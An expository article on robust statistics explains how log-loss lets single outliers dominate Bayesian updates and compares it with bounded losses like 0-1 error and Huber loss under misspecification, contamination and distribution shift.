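# Log-likelihood, outliers and bounded losses: how the choice of loss changes a Bayesian update

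## Likelihoods, losses and how beliefs are updated

Bayesian updating revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses as data arrive. Each hypothesis has a prior probability before the data and a posterior probability after them. The update scores each hypothesis by the logarithm of the probability of each observation under that hypothesis. Replacing this score with another, such as a count of wrong predictions, changes how much a single observation can affect the result. Robust statistics, the study of methods that keep working when some of the data or assumptions are bad, has dealt with choices like this since the 1960s. The choice also matters in machine learning, where classifiers and language models are usually trained with the same logarithmic score.

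### Bayes' rule as a running total

Here, a hypothesis is a full probability distribution over the possible data. For example, "this coin lands heads with probability 0.9" is a hypothesis, but "this coin is unfair" is not, because it doesn't specify the chance of heads and so assigns no probability to any sequence of tosses. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the data that occurred, or the probability density for measurements on a continuous scale. A model is a set of hypotheses, usually labeled by a number θ, called the parameter. In a model of coin tosses, θ can be the chance of heads, with one hypothesis for each possible value.

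Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of a hypothesis proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. For two hypotheses A and B, one can divide one posterior by the other and take logarithms. If the observations x₁, …, xₙ are independent under each hypothesis, the result is

log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ | A) / p(xᵢ | B)].

The left side is the posterior log-odds of A against B. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, and each data point adds one term.

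Codebreakers did this arithmetic by hand. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper published only after it was declassified, Turing (2015) explained the method by working out the odds that a man who had died in his bed had died of heart failure. He supposed, with invented figures, that two thirds of heart-failure deaths happen in bed and only a quarter of other deaths do. The ratio is 8/3, or 4.3 decibans, a deciban being a tenth of a unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The man's father had died of heart failure, which adds 3.8 decibans, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10, for a total of 18.1. Prior odds of 1 to 4 subtract 6, leaving 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. The statistician I. J. Good later called the logarithm of such a ratio the "weight of evidence", as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) recount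 in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

Adding terms calculated separately for each observation requires the observations to be independent given the hypothesis. Turing, for example, had to assume that, among men who die of heart failure, those who sleep on the ground floor are no more likely than the rest to die in bed. If the observations are not independent, the terms can still be added, but each must use the probability of the new observation given the earlier ones.

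### Log-loss and 0-1 error

Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a hypothesis assigned to what happened, or −log p(x | θ). Statisticians also call it negative log-likelihood, and machine-learning researchers call it cross-entropy. It is zero for an outcome that had probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. In the log-odds formula, each data point therefore adds B's log-loss minus A's.

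0-1 error is a cruder loss, equal to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A probabilistic hypothesis predicts the outcome to which it gives the highest probability, so the error is the same whether that probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9, and coin B with probability 0.4. Somebody picks one of them at random, so the prior odds are even, and tosses it three times, getting heads, heads, tails. The calculation below updates the odds using natural logarithms.

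| Toss | Log-loss of A | Log-loss of B | Log-odds of A so far | Errors of A | Errors of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.105 | 0.916 | +0.811 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads | 0.105 | 0.916 | +1.622 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | 2.303 | 0.511 | −0.170 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.513 | 2.343 | −0.170 | 1 | 2 |

After two heads the odds are about 5 to 1 for A. The single tail then moves them to 27 to 32, slightly in favour of B, because A gave tails a probability of only 0.1. The error count favours A instead, because someone who believed in A and called heads each time would have been wrong once, while someone who believed in B and called tails each time would have been wrong twice.

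To turn an error count, or any other loss ℓ(θ, x), into a posterior distribution, one can use the loss-based update, which Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, set out in general form:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−η × Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ)).

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side is divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factor η is the learning rate. With log-loss and η = 1, the exponential is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule. For other losses, the formula needs a justification and η needs a value, which later sections discuss. The choice of η matters even in the coin example, where the error count gives odds for A of 2.7 to 1 if η is 1 and 1.1 to 1 if η is 0.1.

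### What log-loss selects when every hypothesis is wrong

Maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting a model, picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. The logarithm is an increasing function, so this hypothesis also has the highest sum of log-probabilities and therefore the lowest average log-loss.

Suppose now that the data come independently from a true distribution P₀, which may or may not be in the model. By the law of large numbers, the average log-loss of a hypothesis P approaches its expected value under P₀. That expected value splits into two parts:

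expected log-loss of P = entropy of P₀ + KL(P₀ ‖ P).

The entropy is the expected log-loss of P₀ itself, the part nobody can avoid. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of P from P₀:

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = Σₓ p₀(x) log [p₀(x) / p(x)],

with an integral instead of the sum for continuous data. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it changes if P₀ and P trade places, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Because the entropy is the same for every hypothesis, the lowest expected log-loss belongs to whichever hypothesis has the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

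That argument holds even when the truth is not among the candidates. The fit then converges to the KL-closest hypothesis, which statisticians call pseudo-true. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls it "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification". Bayesian posteriors concentrate on the same hypothesis, because the prior contributes one fixed term to the log-odds while the sum over the data keeps growing. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved this for a broad class of models, under conditions on the size of the model and on how much prior probability lies near the closest hypothesis.

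If the real coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, hypotheses A and B are both false. The KL divergence is 0.201 for A and 0.145 for B, and after 300 tosses with 200 heads, the posterior odds for B are about 24 million to 1. Yet A's 0.9 is closer to 2/3 than B's 0.4 in absolute difference. A gambler who trusted A and always called heads would lose a third of the bets, while one who trusted B and always called tails would lose two thirds. Log-loss favours B because it depends on ratios, and A gives tails a probability of 1/10 when they come up a third of the time, which is too low by a factor of more than three. The posterior is therefore nearly certain of a false hypothesis, which is arguably the worse of the two for anyone who only wants to call the next toss.

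The exception is when two hypotheses are tied for closest to the truth. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives an example in which the posterior never converges. The same can happen with our coins. If the real chance of heads is about 0.688, A and B are equally far from it in KL divergence, so the log-odds have no drift and the posterior keeps wandering between near-certainty of A and near-certainty of B.

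### Misspecification, contamination and shift

Three terms for things going wrong will recur, and writers often run them together.

A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is the process that produced the data. Turing also met this problem, when three messages in a new cipher all had V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He put the prior probability of a fixed rule requiring this at one in five million, and the probability of such a coincidence at 1/676 per message, and got odds of about 60 to 1 for the rule. He then called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed for only two possibilities, a permanent rule or pure chance. The pair might instead change from day to day, or VG might stand for some common pair such as TH. More messages would help decide between the first two theories but would not add a third. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*,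 makes the general point that a larger sample reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally does not fix a bad model.

ε-contamination is about the data. A share 1 − ε of the observations comes from the process P that one wants to learn about, and the remaining share ε comes from some other process Q, about which one may know nothing:

P₀ = (1 − ε) P + ε Q.

Q might represent a faulty sensor, a clerk's typing errors or, in classification, a labeller who sometimes marks the wrong class. The number ε is the contamination fraction.

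Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the data came from and the one on which the hypothesis is later used. For example, a hospital may fit a diagnostic model to last year's patients and apply it to this year's, who are older.

Contamination usually brings misspecification with it, because few models include a term for a faulty sensor. But a model can be correctly specified for contaminated data. Suppose the model contains every possible coin, the coin of interest has a 0.9 chance of heads, and in 5% of cases a careless recorder writes "tails" without looking. The records then behave exactly like tosses of a coin with a 0.855 chance of heads. The model contains that coin, so it is correctly specified for the records, and the posterior will settle on 0.855 rather than the coin's true 0.9. This could also be called a shift from the recorded tosses to the real ones. Shift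 can also arise with clean data and a correctly specified model, if the world changes after the fitting. In practice it is often unclear which label applies. As Jewson remarks, an outlier generally counts as a fault of the data, but it may just as well come from a component that the model lacks.

### Why log-loss is the usual choice

The case for log-loss is strong, and anyone who proposes to replace it should know what they are replacing.

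Log-loss rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that heads has probability q and announces p. The expected log-loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero gives p = q. A score is strictly proper if the true belief is the unique best report, as it is here. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the reward is the probability announced for what happened, a forecaster who believes heads has probability 0.7 does best to announce 1. Gneiting and Raftery class 0-1 error as proper but not strictly proper, because announcing the true belief of 0.7 is optimal, but announcing 0.51 or 0.99 gives the same expected error.

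Unlike other strictly proper scores, log-loss depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give a short proof that, for density forecasts, no other differentiable proper score has this property, apart from changes of scale and added constants. Whether a score should ignore the rest of the forecast is debatable. Meteorologists, for example, have long wanted to give some credit to a forecast that puts high probability close to the temperature that occurred.

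Log-loss is also additive. The probability of independent observations is the product of their probabilities, so the log-loss of a whole data set is the sum of the log-losses of its parts. Updating on Monday's data and then on Tuesday's therefore gives the same posterior as updating on both together. Log-loss doesn't require a choice of scale either, because probabilities must sum to 1.

The last argument is efficiency, which measures how close an estimator's variance is to the smallest attainable. If the model is right, and under fairly mild conditions, maximum likelihood attains the smallest variance as the sample grows. For a coin, it estimates the chance of heads, θ, by the share of heads. This estimate has variance θ(1 − θ)/n, and no unbiased estimator has a smaller one. Jewson notes that many alternative losses would also find θ with enough data, but less efficiently. 0-1 error can't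 recover θ for a coin because it only identifies which side comes up more often.

All of this depends on the model being right, or nearly so. Gneiting and Raftery tried several scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast combined five runs of a weather model, and the runs were too close together: the typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery therefore multiplied the spread by a factor r and looked for the r that gave the best average score. Under the improper score, which equals the density the forecast gave to the observed pressure, the best r was 0.05, which would make already overconfident forecasts nearly certain. Under all four strictly proper scores, the best r was above 1, which correctly widens the forecasts. Log-loss gave the highest value, 2.41, against 1.62 for a score that gives credit for near misses. They attribute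 this to a number of cases in which the five runs almost coincided. The resulting forecasts gave very low probability to what then happened, and only a large r, applied to every forecast, kept their log-losses down.

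## How one extreme data point can decide a log-likelihood update

In the air-pressure forecasts, a minority of badly missed cases determined how wide all the forecasts should be. A single data point can also decide a comparison between two hypotheses, even when a hundred others favour the opposite conclusion.

### One hundred points against one

Suppose that two hypotheses both describe a measurement as normally distributed (the bell curve) with variance 1, but one puts the mean at 0 and the other at 1. The log-density of a point x under a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1 is −(x − θ)²/2 minus a constant. The point therefore adds

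x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 1/2

to the log-odds for mean 1. The squares cancel and leave a straight line, which rises forever as x grows.

Suppose the prior odds are even and the first hundred points average exactly 0. Together they add 100 × (0 − 1/2) = −50 to the log-odds, which makes the odds about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 for mean 0. The next measurement is 60, perhaps because somebody typed 60 instead of 0.60. It adds 59.5, so the log-odds end at +9.5, or about 13,000 to 1 for mean 1. A value of 0.60 would have added only 0.1, leaving the log-odds at −49.9.

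| Value of x | Log-loss if the mean is 0 | Log-loss if the mean is 1 | Added to the log-odds for mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 2.9 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 41.4 | +9.5 |
| 60 | 1,800.9 | 1,741.4 | +59.5 |

A value of 60 is extremely unlikely under both hypotheses. Its density is about 10⁻⁷⁵⁶ if the mean is 1 and 10⁻⁷⁸² if the mean is 0, and anyone who saw those figures would suspect the measurement. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it favors a mean of 1 by a factor of about 10²⁶. The problem, as with Turing's cipher, is that the true explanation, here a typing error, is not one of the hypotheses.

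Adding good data increases the size of the bad point needed to reverse the result, but only in proportion to the number of good points. The log-odds equal the number of points times the amount by which their average exceeds 1/2, so a bad point reverses the result whenever it pulls the average above 1/2. Here the average is 60/101, or 0.594. With a thousand good points, a bad point of 60 would not reverse the result, but one of 600 would.

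### No floor, and a fall that depends on the tails

The true hypothesis has a log-loss of about 1.4 on a typical point. On a point at 60, its log-loss is 1,801, as much as on nearly 1,300 typical points combined.

Log-loss has no upper limit, and how quickly it grows depends on the tails of the distribution, the regions far from the centre. The tails are the hardest part of a model to check because few data fall there. If a normal distribution with variance 1 is exactly right, a hundred draws have only about a 0.6% chance of including a value more than 4 away from the mean, so checking the curve against a hundred measurements tests little beyond its middle. The enormous log-loss at 60 comes from extending the formula into a region with no data. Other distributions look much like the normal in the middle but fall off far more slowly, and a later section uses them as noise models.

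An extreme point is one that is improbable under the model, even if its value is not large. In *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*, Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 points from two equally common bell curves centred at −2.5 and 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1/4. They then corrupted 5% of the points by replacing them with random values between −1 and 1. Checking the largest and smallest values would miss these points because they sit in the middle of the data, but a value of 0 is ten standard deviations from either centre. The corrupted points made the maximum likelihood fit go wrong. Dewaskar and colleagues trace this to the KL divergence, because a hypothesis that minimises it has to put enough probability wherever the data fall, including on outliers, so a hypothesis that describes 95% of the data perfectly can have a lower likelihood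 than one that describes all of it badly.

The limiting case is an observation to which a hypothesis gives probability zero. The log-loss is then infinite, and the hypothesis's posterior probability is zero, whatever its prior and however well it predicted everything else. For example, a tail has probability zero under the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads, so one recorded tail eliminates that hypothesis, even after a million heads. This is correct if the coin did land tails. But if the coin does always land heads and the tail was a recording error, the update has eliminated a true hypothesis, and later data can't restore it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. If every hypothesis gives the observation probability zero, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined.

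KL divergence behaves the same way. If contamination puts any probability where P has none, the divergence of P from the contaminated distribution is infinite, even if the contamination fraction is one in a billion. Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid such zeros, though in practice a density of 10⁻⁷⁸² has much the same effect.

### The influence function and the breakdown point

Robust statistics has two standard measures of this fragility. The influence function describes what a tiny amount of contamination at one place does to an estimate. Let T(F) be the value of the estimate when the data have distribution F, and mix into F a small share ε of data that all equal x. The influence function is the resulting change in the estimate, per unit of contamination, as ε shrinks to zero:

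IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε,

where δₓ is the distribution that always gives x. For the mean, this takes one line. If F has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx = μ + ε(x − μ), so

IF(x) = x − μ.

A point's influence on the mean equals its distance from the mean, so it has no upper limit. The sample mean is also the maximum likelihood estimate under the normal model, so fitting that model by minimising log-loss gives an estimate with the same influence function. In a finite sample, adding a point to n others moves their average by 1/(n + 1) of the distance from that average to the new point. Adding the 60 moves the average by 0.594.

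By contrast, when the data are normal with variance 1, the median's influence function is +1.25 for every point above the median and −1.25 for every point below it, so a point at 60 affects the median no more than a point at 1.

If an estimate minimises a total loss, its influence function is proportional to the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameter θ, so influence depends on how steeply the loss changes with θ rather than on its size. The squared error (x − θ)²/2 has derivative θ − x, which grows with the distance between x and θ. The absolute error |x − θ|, which the median minimises, is also unbounded, but its influence is bounded because its derivative is always 1 or −1.

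The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far when replaced with the worst possible values. For the mean of n points it is 1/n, since replacing one point is enough. For the median it is about 1/2, and no estimate of location that shifts by the same amount as the data can have a higher breakdown point.

### The influence of a point on a whole posterior

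A Bayesian update produces a distribution, and a single point might move it, widen it or change its shape. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, extend both measures to this case. An M-posterior is a loss-based update with the learning rate already multiplied into the loss. Its posterior influence function is the rate at which the posterior density at θ changes as a small share of the n observations moves to a new value x₀. Differentiating gives

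PIF(x₀; θ) = n × π(θ) × [m(θ) − m̄].

Here π(θ) is the posterior density, m(θ) is the average loss of θ on the existing data minus its loss on x₀, and m̄ is the posterior average of m(θ). m(θ) is high when θ fits the new point, x₀, much better than it fits the existing data on average. The density rises where m(θ) is above m̄ and falls where it is below.

The Gaussian likelihood, which is the normal model again, has loss (x − θ)²/2. The terms in θ² cancel, as the squares did in the two-hypothesis example, and the formula reduces to

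PIF(x₀; θ) = n × π(θ) × (x₀ − x̄) × (θ − θ̄),

where x̄ is the average of the data and θ̄ the posterior mean. This is a straight line in x₀, so there is no limit to it. Marusic and colleagues prove that no prior prevents this, short of one that puts all its probability on a single value.

They contrast the Gaussian log-likelihood with the Huber loss, which is squared error up to a threshold and a straight line beyond it. The Huber loss's derivative never exceeds the threshold, and they prove that its posterior influence function is bounded for any prior with a bounded density. They plot the influence functions for both losses, using a sample of 100 points and a threshold of 1. As x₀ moves away from the data, the Gaussian curve keeps climbing and the Huber curve levels off. In the two-hypothesis example, the Huber loss at x = 60 would be 59.5 for mean 0 and 58.5 for mean 1, so the point would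 add 1 to the log-odds instead of 59.5.

The posterior from a Gaussian likelihood also has the lowest possible breakdown point, 1/n. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior is normal with mean Σxᵢ/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). Changing one observation by d shifts the posterior by d/(n + 1) but leaves its width the same, because the width depends on the number of observations, not their values. If the model allows any mean, the hundred points and the 60 give a posterior mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The correct value, 0, is then almost six standard deviations away, and nothing in the posterior indicates a conflict.

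Part of this false confidence comes from fixing the variance at 1. If the hundred good points have variance 1 and the analyst estimates the variance too, the 60 inflates the estimate to about 36. The uncertainty about the mean becomes six times as wide, so 0 is again a plausible value. But the estimate of the mean is still off by 0.59, and the hundred good measurements now look far noisier than they are.

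A model with the wrong shape can also cause trouble, even when there are no bad data. Marusic and colleagues generated 2,000 points from three skewed clusters and fitted a mixture of bell curves. The Gaussian likelihood produced five clusters, because covering the long sides of the real ones took extra curves. The version with the Huber loss recovered three.

Limiting the influence of each point can also create errors. A Huber-type update on 1,000 clean observations from an exponential distribution, which is heavily skewed, produced a posterior tightly concentrated around a rate above the true value of 1. Removing this bias required an explicit correction.

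Losses like Huber's raise the breakdown point to 1/2 if the prior is flat. If the loss itself is bounded and the prior is a proper distribution with finite variance, there is no breakdown point, because even replacing every observation can't send the posterior infinitely far away. Marusic and colleagues consider this undesirable, since a catastrophic failure can't show up in such a posterior. Their argument shows only that the posterior mean of |θ| is at most its prior mean times exp(2nB), where n is the number of observations and B is the ceiling on the loss. For 100 observations and a ceiling of 1, that factor is about 10⁸⁷. The limit is crude and the real movement may be far smaller, but the lack of a breakdown point doesn't guarantee that the posterior stays close to the truth.

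### One household in 16,500

Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, is maximum likelihood with normal noise, so its influence is unbounded too. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) found an example in a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico. Across about 16,500 households, access to small loans appeared to lower business profits by 4.55 dollars every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. They evaluated the influence function at every household and found one whose removal should raise the estimate by 4.95. When they removed it and refitted, the estimate rose from −4.55 to +0.40 and the standard error fell to 3.19, so this household had accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance.

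The original estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign does not overturn a firm conclusion. The effect of removing 15 households, chosen to reverse the result, is more troubling. The estimate became +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant in the opposite direction.

A Bayesian analysis of the same trial was no more robust. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, used a Gaussian likelihood and got the same average effect, −4.55, with zero well inside the 95% interval. Dropping at most 0.1% of the households changed the sign of the posterior mean. Dropping a different set, at most 0.36%, moved the whole interval below zero.

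Broderick and colleagues warn against blaming outliers for all of this. In their simulations, with normal noise and a correct model, dropping under 1% of 5,000 points sometimes reversed the sign of an effect when the effect was small compared with the noise. They also reanalysed a Mexican study of cash transfers that had already discarded the largest consumption figures. Removing three more data points still changed whether some effects on better-off households were significant.

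An unbounded influence function means that a single hypothetical data point could change the result by an arbitrarily large amount. Dropping observations measures how much the actual data points affected the result. An analysis can fail either test and pass the other. A robust loss limits the effect of a hypothetical outlier, but it won't necessarily make the result less sensitive to dropping observations.

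### Logistic regression: the outcome can't be extreme, but the input can

In classification the outcome is a label, 0 or 1, so it cannot take an extreme value such as 60. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, computes s = a + bx from an input x, with an intercept a and a slope b, and gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). With several inputs, each has its own slope. If the label turns out to be 0, the log-loss is log(1 + exp(s)), which is almost exactly s once s is large. Doubling s from 20 to 40 therefore doubles the log-loss from about 20 to about 40, whereas doubling the distance in the normal model roughly quadruples it. The logistic log-loss grows more slowly but is still unbounded.

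For a label y, the derivative of the log-loss is p − y with respect to the intercept and (p − y)x with respect to the slope. Because p − y always lies between −1 and 1, a wrong label at an ordinary input has limited influence. But x is unbounded, so a wrong label at an extreme input can make the slope derivative arbitrarily large.

Suppose two hypotheses have intercept 0 and slopes of 1 and 2. A label of 0 at x = 1 gives log-losses of 1.31 and 2.13, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds for the flatter slope. The same label at x = 60 gives log-losses of 60 and 120, which adds 60. If the label at x = 60 is 1, as both hypotheses predict, both log-losses are practically zero and so is the point's effect on the log-odds. A single point does the most damage when its input is extreme and its label is wrong. Many mislabelled points with ordinary inputs can also distort the fit. In *Robust Inference with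 Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2002) found that maximum likelihood can mislead when responses are misclassified or inputs are extreme.

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that added outliers can drive the slopes in a logistic regression to zero, but never drive the estimates to infinity. Some statisticians had assumed that one outlier could make a logistic slope arbitrarily large, as it can in linear regression.

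The argument starts from the fit in which every coefficient is zero. This fit gives every label probability 1/2, so its log-loss is log 2, about 0.69, per observation, however far away the outliers are. The best fit can't have a higher total log-loss than this fit. If the two classes overlap in the original data, so that no line separates them perfectly, very steep slopes would put some original observation so far on the wrong side that its log-loss alone would exceed the zero fit's total. The best fit therefore never has very steep slopes, whatever outliers one adds.

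The slopes can vanish because of the same ceiling. If two outliers share one very distant input, one labelled 0 and the other 1, any appreciable slope in that direction produces a confident mistake on one of them, unless the boundary between the classes passes close to them. With one such pair for each slope, each far out along a different input, no boundary can avoid these mistakes without fitting some of the original data badly. The best fit then makes all the slopes nearly zero.

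The number of outliers needed is thus at most twice the number of slopes, however large the sample. For a model with ten slopes and 1,000 observations, adding 20 points is enough, which is about 2% of the total. Replacing good observations instead of adding outliers can destroy the overlap between the classes, and then any sensible estimator can go to infinity.

A single extreme point can make a fitted model classify little better than guessing. Croux and colleagues modelled whether blood vessels in the fingers constricted after a breath, using the volume and rate of the breath as inputs, and got slopes of 5.2 and 4.6 from 39 observations. They then added one artificial observation with label 1 and moved it along a diagonal. It had no visible effect at very high values of both inputs, where the model already predicted a 1. At very low values, it pulled both slopes towards zero, and the share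 of correct classifications fell close to 50%.

When logistic slopes shrink to zero, the failure is easy to miss because the standard errors don't explode, as they do when the slopes explode. Without that warning, the result looks like an ordinary finding that the inputs have little effect. A Bayesian prior centred on zero, which is a common choice, doesn't protect against this because it also pulls the slopes towards zero.

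Croux and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100 observations and two true slopes of 0.141. When they added 11 mislabelled points whose inputs were spread about three times as widely as the rest, the average estimated slopes fell to about 0.02. The share of original observations classified correctly fell only from 64% to 59%, so someone watching only the error rate might have missed the problem. A version of maximum likelihood that gave no weight to points with extreme inputs kept the estimated slopes close to their true values, but on clean data its mean squared error for the slopes was nearly twice that of ordinary maximum likelihood. This version also discards correctly labelled points with extreme inputs, which did no harm to the estimates.

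## What distribution shift does to log-loss and to 0-1 error

So far the extreme points were in the data used for the update, but they can also appear later, when someone applies the fitted hypothesis to new cases. If only a few of the cases change, 0-1 error can't move much, while log-loss can move by any amount. If most of them change, both can get much worse.

### A limit for bounded losses

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event A:

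TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

"The prediction is wrong" is an event, so the expected 0-1 error under P and under Q differs by at most TV(P, Q). The same idea covers any loss ℓ between 0 and B. Its expected value under P is the area under P(ℓ > t) as t runs from 0 to B, so

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = ∫₀ᴮ [Q(ℓ > t) − P(ℓ > t)] dt ≤ B × TV(P, Q).

For each t, "the loss exceeds t" is an event, so the bracket is at most TV(P, Q). The interval has length B, so the expected loss can rise by at most B · TV(P, Q). Swapping P and Q gives the same limit on a fall. The limit can't be improved in general, because a loss that equals B where Q gives more probability than P, and 0 elsewhere, reaches it.

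Log-loss has no upper bound, so even a small distribution shift can raise its expected value by any amount. If a share δ of cases moves to outcomes with log-loss K, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most δ, but the expected log-loss rises by δ × K minus those cases' previous contribution to it. Under a normal model with variance 1, moving one case in a million to a distance of 1,414 from the mean raises the expected log-loss by about 1.

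Suppose a classifier has an average log-loss of 0.10 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). Then 2% of cases shift to inputs where the model assigns the true label a probability of one in a million. Each of those cases has a log-loss of 13.8 nats, which adds about 0.28 to the average and nearly quadruples it. The 0-1 error rises by at most 0.02. If the probability were one in a billion, the average log-loss would rise by about 0.41, but the 0-1 error would still rise by at most 0.02.

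Whether log-loss or 0-1 error is more useful depends on how people use the predictions. Someone who only needs the label is little affected by the shift, but someone who bets at the stated odds, or skips a medical test because the stated risk is one in a million, has a serious problem that barely shows up in the error rate.

The limit also bounds how much worse the hypothesis chosen before the shift can be than the best one after it. Suppose h has the lowest expected loss under P, and h* has the lowest under Q. Moving from P to Q can raise the loss of h by at most B × TV(P, Q) and lower the loss of h* by at most the same amount. Since h starts with a loss no higher than that of h*, it is at most 2B × TV(P, Q) worse under Q, a guarantee that log-loss lacks. In the 2% example, the classifier with the lowest error rate before the shift has an error rate afterwards at most 4 percentage points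 above that of the best one available.

### Fitting a line to a curve

The limit is useful only if the total variation distance is small, and a mild-looking shift can make it large. Adding faint static to every photograph in a collection may push the distance close to 1, because almost none of the new images could have come from the old collection. We can then conclude only that a loss between 0 and B stays in that range.

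A simple example shows how badly things can go. Suppose y = x² exactly, with no noise and no outliers, and the model contains only straight lines. Let the inputs be spread evenly over an interval with midpoint m, and write x = m + u. Then

x² = m² + 2mu + u².

The last term is symmetric around the midpoint m, so it adds nothing to the slope of the least-squares line. That slope is 2m, which is 1 over [0, 1] and 3 over [1, 2].

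The least-squares line fitted to x² over [0, 1] is x − 1/6, and its error there is at most 1/6. At x = 2 the line gives 1.83, while the true value is 4. Its average squared error over [1, 2] is 241 times its average over [0, 1].

A bounded loss doesn't help. If a prediction counts as wrong when it misses by more than 0.2, the line has no errors over [0, 1] but is wrong on 97% of [1, 2]. Fitting with a different loss would not have produced a line that suits both intervals either. Writing x = 1 + v gives x² = v² + (2v + 1), so the curve over [1, 2] is the curve over [0, 1] plus a straight line of slope 2. The best slope is therefore exactly 2 higher on the second interval for any loss that depends only on the size of the miss.

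This is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If the model is correctly specified, the shift does not change which hypothesis is best, because the true hypothesis has the lowest expected log-loss at every input.

Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, uses a line fitted to a quadratic to distinguish misspecification error from overfitting. More data removes overfitting, in which noise drives the estimate, but it doesn't remove misspecification error, because different hypotheses are best in different settings. Steinhardt is mostly concerned with unobserved quantities, such as a shopper's preferences. If people want cold drinks on warm days and the model has no temperature variable, the fitted model may attribute the preference to something else that varied with the weather.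 It may predict purchases well and still be wrong about what shoppers want, so it may fail when prices or products change.

Steinhardt proposes calling a parameter value good if it predicts well across many distributions, including ones that could have occurred but didn't. This is a sensible target, but as Steinhardt admits, it is less clear how to train for it, since data from those other distributions are usually missing.

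One reader commented on the post that a capable learner would simply try a quadratic, which is the right remedy when the curve is visible in the data. Over [0, 1], though, the curve departs from the best line by only about 0.07 on average. If the measurements had noise with a standard deviation of 1, it would take about 700 of them to reduce the standard error of the estimated curvature to half the curvature itself.

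Another remedy is to refit with more weight on the training points whose inputs will be common later. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that grade answers, states that such weighting can recover the expected loss on the new inputs, provided that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the old inputs cover the new ones. The line example meets the first condition but not the second, because no weighting of points in [0, 1] supplies information about [1, 2].

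### Measurements on trained networks

Researchers often test image classifiers under shift by adding blur, noise or fog to the test images without changing the labels. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) did this at the highest of five severity levels. The table gives the average log-losses for two networks before and after recalibration by isotonic regression, which adjusts the predicted probabilities using held-out clean images. The last column gives the log-loss of assigning every class the same probability.

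| Test set and method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), original network | 0.80 | 3.61 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100, isotonic regression | 1.21 | 7.90 | 4.61 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), original network | 0.84 | 3.25 | 6.91 |
| ImageNet, isotonic regression | 1.06 | 9.60 | 6.91 |

On corrupted images, the recalibrated probabilities had a higher log-loss than an uninformative prediction would have had. This is probably because isotonic regression can give classes a probability at or near zero, which makes the log-loss very large when one of those classes is correct.

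Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so it can't exceed 1. On the corrupted ImageNet images, it differed little between isotonic regression (0.113) and temperature scaling (0.101), which divides all the network's raw scores by one number. Their log-losses were much further apart, at 9.60 and 3.27.

The rise was even larger in a regression on photographs of faces, where a network predicted a number and an uncertainty for it. The median log-loss over ten training runs rose from 0.39 to 8.36, and the middle half of the runs ranged from 3.94 to 12.75. Blending the prediction with a broad fallback distribution, which got more weight the further an input lay from the training data, lowered the median to 1.57. The same method barely changed log-loss on corrupted ImageNet images, which was 3.28 with the method and 3.25 without it.

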